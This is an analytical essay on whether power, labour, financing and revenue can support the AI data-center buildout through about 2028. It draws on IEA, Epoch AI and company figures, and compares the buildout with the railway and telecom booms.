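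Builders also need workers. Crusoe is building a data center for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, that will draw 1.2 gigawatts and has had about 5,000 people on site. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 people, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint". He expects electricians' wages to double or triple, and builders to order more of each data center as prefabricated blocks from factories in Asia.

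Neighbours can refuse a project no matter how much its developer offers. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion, according to a count cited by the IEA. Generators also need air-pollution permits, and the requirements vary by place. Patel points out that xAI built its Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, but went across the state border to build a power plant.

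### Paying to skip the queue

A company that cannot wait for the grid can generate its own power on site, which the industry calls "behind the meter". Large combined-cycle gas plants, which use their exhaust heat to make steam, are the cheapest way to do this, at about $1,500 per kilowatt, but their turbines have the longest waits. Companies are therefore buying smaller, less efficient machines, including turbines adapted from jet engines, truck-style piston engines and fuel cells. The cloud company Nebius is running ship engines for a Microsoft data center in New Jersey. Boom Supersonic, which also hopes to sell a supersonic airliner, plans to be able to make 2 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2028.

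Patel thinks AI companies can afford up to $3,500 per kilowatt. They also need more machines than it would take to meet their average demand, because engines break down and the load of an AI data center can swing by more than half its capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that on-site gas plants have to be 30 to 70 percent larger than the demand they serve.

For a rough estimate of the added cost, suppose a gigawatt of chips draws 1.25 gigawatts with losses, and its owner installs 50 percent more generating capacity than that at $3,500 per kilowatt. The plant costs $6.6 billion, or about $0.86 billion a year if paid off over 15 years with a 10 percent return. Fuel adds $0.42 billion a year if gas costs $4 per million Btu and the generators burn 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour. The total is about $1.3 billion a year before maintenance, compared with $0.9 billion for grid power.

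The extra $0.4 billion raises the data center's yearly cost by less than 4 percent. Over five years it adds up to $2 billion, which the owner recovers if on-site power gets the chips working about two and a half months sooner. A grid connection would take several years, so on-site power is clearly the better choice.

How much on-site generation companies can get is much less certain. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images showed that only about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building. The IEA also doubts that on-site power is always faster, because turbines are scarce for everyone. Patel expects about half of all new capacity to be behind the meter by the end of the decade, and says his firm tracks orders for hundreds of gigawatts from 16 manufacturers of gas-powered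 equipment. The IEA's evidence from construction sites is firmer than orders, which can be cancelled, as reactor builders found in the 1970s. But satellite images can't show plants for 2029 that companies have only just ordered, so the IEA's figure is probably too low if the boom lasts.

Nuclear power will arrive later. By the end of 2025, data-center companies had signed agreements for 45 gigawatts of small modular reactors, which are designed to be built in factories. The IEA expects the first projects around 2030 and notes that the agreements lack firm financing.

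### What other customers pay

AI companies can pay electricity prices that other customers cannot. A clear example comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, including the data-center cluster in Northern Virginia. PJM uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available in a future year, so that there is enough supply at the busiest hours. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 to $270 for the next year, $329 for the one after, and $333 for the year beginning in June 2027.

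A household that draws 2 kilowatts at the busiest hour, and whose supplier passes on the whole cost, pays $21 a year for capacity at $29 per megawatt-day. At $333 it pays $243, more than a tenth of a typical American electricity bill. A one-gigawatt AI data center that draws 1.25 gigawatts pays about $150 million a year at the higher price, which is 1.4 percent of its total cost. The price rise that upset voters across the region therefore added little to the costs of the data centers that helped cause it.

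PJM's independent market monitor blamed data centers for most of the first increase, though plant closures and stricter rules for counting capacity also contributed. The last two prices would have been higher without a cap, which PJM adopted after Pennsylvania's governor complained. In the most recent of these auctions, in December 2025, PJM still fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target. A tenfold price increase had not produced enough new plants, at least not in time, and the cap weakened the incentive to build them.

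Elsewhere the effect on prices is harder to find. The IEA found no clear relationship between changes in electricity prices and demand from 2019 to 2024. American states where demand grew faster generally did not have larger price increases. A new customer can even lower bills where the grid has spare capacity, because it shares the fixed cost of existing lines and plants. Where supply is tight, it brings expensive plants into use and forces new investment. State averages can hide price rises near clusters of data centers, and the period ends before most of the AI boom, so this evidence is of little use for predicting prices over the next few years.

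Customers' bills could also rise to cover unused plants if utilities build for data centers that never open, as happened when utilities overestimated demand in the 1970s. Utilities or regulators in 24 states have proposed or adopted rules to prevent this. Typical rules require a data center to put up collateral, pay for a minimum amount of power for as long as 20 years, and pay a fee if it leaves early. Several of the largest technology companies have also signed a pledge, led by the White House, to keep their infrastructure costs off household bills. The IEA thinks such measures protect utilities better than they protect households. Georgia's legislature, for example, abandoned a bill that would have banned utilities from charging households for data-center investments.

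Pollution may add to the opposition. The IEA projects that natural gas will supply about 60 percent of the electricity for American data centers in 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

### A cap or a delay?

Epoch AI's 2024 study expected power to run short before chips, for several practical reasons. Only 27 American power plants could deliver more than 2.5 gigawatts, and the newest ones above 3 gigawatts had taken about five years to build. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that there were sites for a one-gigawatt data center but that finding one for five gigawatts would be hard. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to one of its sites, but two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300 because they thought Amazon was avoiding its share of grid costs. Even so, the study concluded that a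 company willing to pay for new power stations could get far more electricity if it planned three to five years ahead.

Patel argues that power will not hold back AI in the United States, mainly because the supply chain for power is simple compared with the one for chips. Dozens of companies can make an engine, but only ASML makes EUV tools. He also thinks the existing grid has room, because utilities size it for the hottest days of the year. He estimates that if batteries or backup generators covered those few hours, data centers could use another 200 gigawatts the rest of the time, though he concedes that the rules for this would not be easy to write. Similarly, the IEA thinks better grid technology and more flexible contracts could let up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts in the world's connection queues connect sooner.

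Events since 2024 mostly support Patel's view, since the main shortage has moved from electricity to wafers and memory. His view also explains why he expects no large data centers in orbit this decade, although solar power there is nearly free. Testing chips on the ground, packing them and launching them might take six months, a tenth of their five-year life, to save on electricity, which is one of the smaller costs.

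His argument gets weaker if growth continues at the present pace. Suppose data centers add 50 gigawatts in 2027 and 100 in 2028, with 70 percent of that in the United States, about its current share. Including losses, the American additions in 2028 would need 88 gigawatts of supply, about 7 percent of the country's 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity. This is possible, since American utilities grew that fast in the 1960s, but they had a trained workforce, enough factories and few objectors. Another doubling in 2029 would require capacity to grow by about 15 percent in one year. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the IEA expects American electricity use to grow by close to 2 percent a year until 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade.

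The three big turbine makers can together produce perhaps 60 gigawatts a year for customers worldwide. So on-site power could probably carry AI through 2027, but by 2028 or 2029 the industry would need the smaller engines, the batteries and the spare grid capacity all at once. EUV tools would also run short at about that time. Whichever shortage came first, the power shortage would be a supply lag rather than a physical or economic limit, because no physical law prevents generating more electricity and AI companies would pay several times the present price for it.

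Local opposition could turn part of this lag into a policy limit. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and has only recently begun accepting applications again, for 200 megawatts. If a few of the American states with the most data centers did the same, AI companies could build elsewhere, but they would have to join other queues. Bidding more would not help them much, because most of the people who object would not receive the money.

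## Can AI revenue pay for the data centers?

AI companies can get more chips and electricity by waiting or paying extra, but customers eventually have to pay for the data centers. If customers pay too little, investors will stop funding new ones, and the growth of AI computing will reach an economic limit. By the rough calculation below, AI revenue would have to grow 60 to 100 percent a year through 2028 to cover what the largest companies plan to spend in 2026 and 2027. Revenue is growing much faster than that now, but from a small base.

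### The cost of a gigawatt

A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning it. These figures, combined with the factors Epoch AI uses to spread the purchase price over the years, give an approximate breakdown.

| Part | Cost ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
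| Servers, including AI chips and their memory | 21 | 56% |
| Networking | 3 | 8% |
| Building, cooling and power equipment | 14 | 36% |

If a fifth of data-center investment goes to energy, as the IEA estimates, power equipment accounts for about half of the last row.

Estimates of the total vary with the chips and with the meaning of "gigawatt". Epoch AI's $38 billion is for a gigawatt of servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need additional power for cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but only about $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole site, including cooling. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips are more expensive. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate of about 3,557 racks per gigawatt at $9.1 million each, or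 $32 billion before the building and networking. The calculations below use a round $50 billion per gigawatt, of which $35 billion is for servers and networking.

The factory that makes the processors receives only 2.5 to 3 percent of this money, or about $1.1 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* by the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon. Much of the rest of the chip price is the designer's profit. Rasgon calculated that buyers could get nearly 19 percent more racks for the same money if they used custom chips with a profit margin of around 50 percent.

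### How long do the chips last?

A company that buys $35 billion of servers spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use them, and each year's portion is called depreciation. Over seven years, depreciation is $5 billion a year, and over three years it is $11.7 billion. The company pays the same cash either way, but with the shorter life it reports $6.7 billion less profit in each of the first three years.

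Investors also want a return on their money. The yearly income that repays an investment with a return is

yearly income = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

where r is the yearly return and n is the number of years the equipment earns money. The table assumes a 10 percent return and a building that lasts 15 years. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| Years the chips stay in use | Servers and networking | Building and power equipment | Running costs | Revenue needed |
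|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 17 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 12 |
| 7 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 10 |

Epoch AI's model, which assumes cheaper chips, puts the cost at $8.5 billion a year in its central case, about $13 billion if the servers last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. Chip life affects the yearly cost more than borrowing rates do. Cutting chip life from five years to three raises the yearly cost by 40 percent, while increasing the required return from 6 to 10 percent raises it by about 13 percent.

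22V Research (2026), which advises investors, reports that the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda recently agreed to rental deals at about $16 million a year per megawatt of Vera Rubin chips, or $16 billion per gigawatt. At that rent, an owner earns about $4 billion a year per gigawatt on top of the 10 percent return if the chips last five years, but falls about $1 billion a year short of that return if they last three.

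Chips can also lose their value long before they break. If rents fell as fast as compute per dollar improves, the rent on an old chip would drop by a third every year. A gigawatt of data center capacity that earned $16 billion in its first year would earn about $3.3 billion in its fifth, barely enough to cover the building and the running costs. After those costs, five years of rent would leave about $28 billion to pay for servers that cost $35 billion. Owners can avoid this loss by signing tenants to long contracts at a fixed price, but then the tenants, often AI labs, pay high rents for old chips. So far, shortages have kept rents from falling that fast.

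### Capital spending in 2026 and 2027

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, adds up the capital expenditure (capex) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The 2026 figure comes mostly from the companies' forecasts, and the 2027 figure is the researchers' estimate.

| Year | Capex of the five companies ($ billion) | Change |
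|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | – |
| 2023 | 150 | −3% |
| 2024 | 226 | +51% |
| 2025 | 381 | +69% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | +98% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | +44% |

The market research firm TrendForce's forecast is higher because it also counts the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and probably because it came four months later. TrendForce expects the nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106 percent more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50 to 60 percent. Growth slows in 2027 in both sets of figures.

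Part of the rise in spending goes to higher prices. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while shipments grow only 36 percent. The average server would cost about 41 percent more, partly because servers are becoming more powerful and partly because parts are scarce, especially memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory now makes up 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Customers are also paying some suppliers in advance, which raises spending now but doesn't add any compute yet.

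If, for example, shortages raised the price of the same equipment by 15 percent, a 60 percent rise in spending would buy only 39 percent more of it. Newer chips still do more per dollar, but shortages reduce that gain. The price effect differs between sellers. Dell told investors its AI server revenue doubled in a year mainly because it sold more units.

The forecasts of spending and construction are hard to reconcile. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $1.5 trillion would pay for 30 gigawatts, well short of the 50 that SemiAnalysis expects for 2027. Smaller cloud companies and property developers will pay for some of the difference, and some new buildings will probably stand without servers at first.

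AI investment is already large relative to the economy. Epoch AI estimates that spending on data centers and their equipment came to 1.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, up from an earlier share of 0.7 percent. The estimate covers data-center construction, networking equipment, and computer spending above the 2015–2022 trend. Wachter and Wachter put the share at 2.4 percent for all of 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027. Their figures are higher partly because they include what the five companies spend abroad and on things like Amazon's warehouses.

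### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI sell most of the output of the leading AI models. The table shows their results for the second and third quarters of 2026, from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

| Company and quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth from previous quarter | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) | Adjusted operating margin |
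|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second | 11.6 | 144% | +1.0 | 19% |
| Anthropic, third | 17.0 | 47% | −0.6 | 15% |
| OpenAI, second | 6.7 | 18% | −10.1 (adjusted) | −150% |
| OpenAI, third | 10.0 | almost 50% | −10.9 (adjusted) | −109% |

The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made this way. Anthropic's adjusted margin also leaves out stock-based pay and $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations.

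The two companies' combined revenue grew 47 percent from the second quarter to the third. At that pace, it would grow 4.7-fold in a year. Even OpenAI, the slower-growing of the two, had almost three times as much revenue as a year earlier. But MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Customers who pay by use can cut back quickly.

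Anthropic's return to a loss shows how expensive compute has become. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) traces the loss to compute rented on short notice, which Anthropic said costs much more than compute under its multi-year deals. Anthropic is replacing these rentals with long-term capacity and has committed to spending $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

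Anthropic can easily pay the first instalments. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised another $79 billion in its initial public offering in November. The later payments depend on future growth, or on money from investors who still expect that growth.

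OpenAI already relies on investors. It spent about $21 billion in the third quarter and earned $10 billion, so investors covered more than half of its costs.

### How much revenue would be enough?

The nine companies TrendForce tracks plan to spend about $2.5 trillion in 2026 and 2027 combined. At $50 billion each, that would buy 50 one-gigawatt data centers. If the chips last five years, the data centers would need to bring in about $600 billion a year. AI companies also have to pay for staff, sales and research. At Anthropic, compute and infrastructure took almost 60 percent of third-quarter revenue. If that share is typical, customers would have to pay AI companies about $1 trillion a year.

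*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole market for generative AI was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. To pay for the data centers, the market would have to grow three- to fivefold by the end of 2028, or 60 to 100 percent a year. If the chips last only three years, the required growth is 85 to 130 percent a year.

The calculation leaves out two things that roughly offset each other. Some of the $2.5 trillion pays for ordinary cloud computing, which lowers the required revenue, but revenue also has to cover the cost of data centers built before 2026. Google and Meta will also use some of their compute to improve search and advertising, so part of the benefit won't show up as AI sales.

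So far, revenue has grown far faster than required. You and Bye report that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They suggest that coding agents, which became much more useful in late 2025, may have caused a temporary surge, as the release of ChatGPT did earlier. After that release, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. They point out that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI transforms the whole economy.

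The required revenue also rises with each round of spending. If the nine companies raised their spending another 60 percent in 2028, to about $2.4 trillion, they would need almost $600 billion a year in additional revenue to cover that year's purchases alone.

### Demand for tokens

Demand for AI computing may be growing faster than the supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, depending on the length of the requests. Demand at current prices could be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could easily handle short questions but might not keep up with the long requests that coding agents send.

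Supply in that estimate grows 3.4× a year, as companies install more and better chips. Demand seems to be growing about 10× a year, judging by the tokens that Google and other providers process. The figure for potential demand assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day.

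Token counts are a poor guide to revenue because many tokens come from small, cheap models and prices keep falling. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, and supply has turned out to grow faster than it assumed. In November, it found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year.

The high price of short-term compute is better evidence of a shortage, because buyers are actually paying it. However, some of those buyers are labs spending their investors' money, so the high price does not prove that the final customers will pay enough to cover the data centers.

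### What the investment implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter worked out how much more productive the AI industry would have to become for the spending through 2027 to break even. They treat the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022 as just enough to replace worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned $155 billion / 0.25 = $620 billion worth.

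In their model, the most profitable amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity jumps by a factor m, the companies want m times as much equipment. They buy the extra amount once and then keep replacing a quarter of the larger total every year. From 2024 to 2027, their total spending is

620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m) = 2,452

in billions of dollars, which gives m ≈ 2.7. The industry's yearly output would then rise from about $870 billion to $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027. The model gives a third of output to the owners of the equipment, so they would receive about $490 billion a year more. That is fairly close to the $600 billion worked out above for two years of data centers.

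This is far more than some economists expect from AI. Wachter and Wachter contrast it with Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7 percent over ten years. They calculate that AI would add 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030 even if it makes no further leap. If Acemoglu is right, many of the data centers will probably lose money.

The calculation shows what managers must believe if they are investing sensibly, but that belief could be wrong. The paper acknowledges that the boom may be a bubble and that companies competing for the same market may together build too much. But even if each company expected to be the only survivor, the required jump would range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

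The result also depends on the starting point. If only half of the 2022 spending was for AI-type equipment and the other half continued unchanged, the required jump would be 4.4. But if part of the recent spending only paid for scarce memory, the companies bought less equipment than the dollar figures suggest, and the required jump is smaller. The paper's gigawatt figures are less reliable because they use a price of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the yearly cost of a gigawatt rather than the purchase price.

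### Could spending stall around 2028?

Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50 percent to represent maximum uncertainty, not as a forecast. In the simplest version of the model, the companies spend $1.7 trillion in 2028 in the hope of a jump. If none comes in 2029, spending that year falls to about $740 billion, below its 2026 level. Without any further jump, it eventually settles at about $440 billion a year, enough to replace old equipment. With two jumps, replacement alone would cost $3.2 trillion a year.

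A more realistic version of the model spreads these changes over several years. In either version, spending can fall sharply even if AI works and the earlier investment paid off, because companies need fewer new data centers once they have caught up with demand.

Some people in the industry expect no such fall. Amodei has predicted spending of "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". According to a summary of an August 2026 Epoch AI case study of Anthropic, financing is "unlikely to be the immediate blocker" to growth in compute, which fits the company's strong cash position. But the main worry about 2028 was not an immediate shortage of money.

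Many of the people who make or sell forecasts also profit from the boom. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was preparing to sell $81 billion of shares. Anthropic (2026) directed buyers to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley for the prospectus, and gave the banks handling the sale an option on another 147 million shares, worth about $12 billion. Each 1 percent in fees on the sale would be worth about $0.8 billion. The chipmaker AMD may guarantee some of the debt for Anthropic's future data centers, which would help AMD sell chips. Jonathan Wachter works for the hedge fund Point72. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong, but a warning deserves extra weight when it comes from a bank that earns fees from AI companies.

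Borrowing has also become more expensive. Meta recently paid 7.5 percent interest on $12.55 billion of bonds for a data center in Texas. By the arithmetic above, higher interest alone would not make most data centers unprofitable, but it leaves less profit to cover the loss if chips lose their value early.

### The railway and telecom booms

AI investment is still smaller, relative to the economy, than Britain's railway boom, when investment peaked at about 7 percent of national output in 1847. Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new line in 1846 alone, and companies never built about a third of the lines it authorised during the boom. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Buyers had paid only a deposit on their shares and owed the rest in instalments during construction, so many had to keep paying for lines they no longer believed in. An AI lab with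 long-term contracts for compute would be in a similar position if its revenue stopped growing.

Telecom investment in the United States peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s, according to Wachter and Wachter. Companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, partly because people in the industry kept repeating that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and by 2003 the industry had cut its investment by about half. That mistake is a reason for caution about the estimate that demand for tokens grows 10× a year, although this estimate at least comes from counts of tokens that providers have processed.

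AI investment will pass the telecom peak by a wide margin in 2026, by Wachter and Wachter's broader measure. If the five companies kept increasing their spending by 44 percent a year after 2027, it would reach the railway peak of 7 percent of GDP in about 2029.

Both earlier booms ruined many investors but left useful networks behind. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843 and more than 6,000 in 1850, and trains used most of the lines for generations. Internet traffic eventually filled much of the spare fibre, which later owners had bought cheaply.

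An AI bust would leave less behind, because servers and networking make up about two-thirds of the cost of a data center and lose most of their value within a few years. The buildings and grid connections would last longer. And if chips kept improving at their recent pace, companies that stopped buying for three years could then get about 3.3 times as much compute for the same money.
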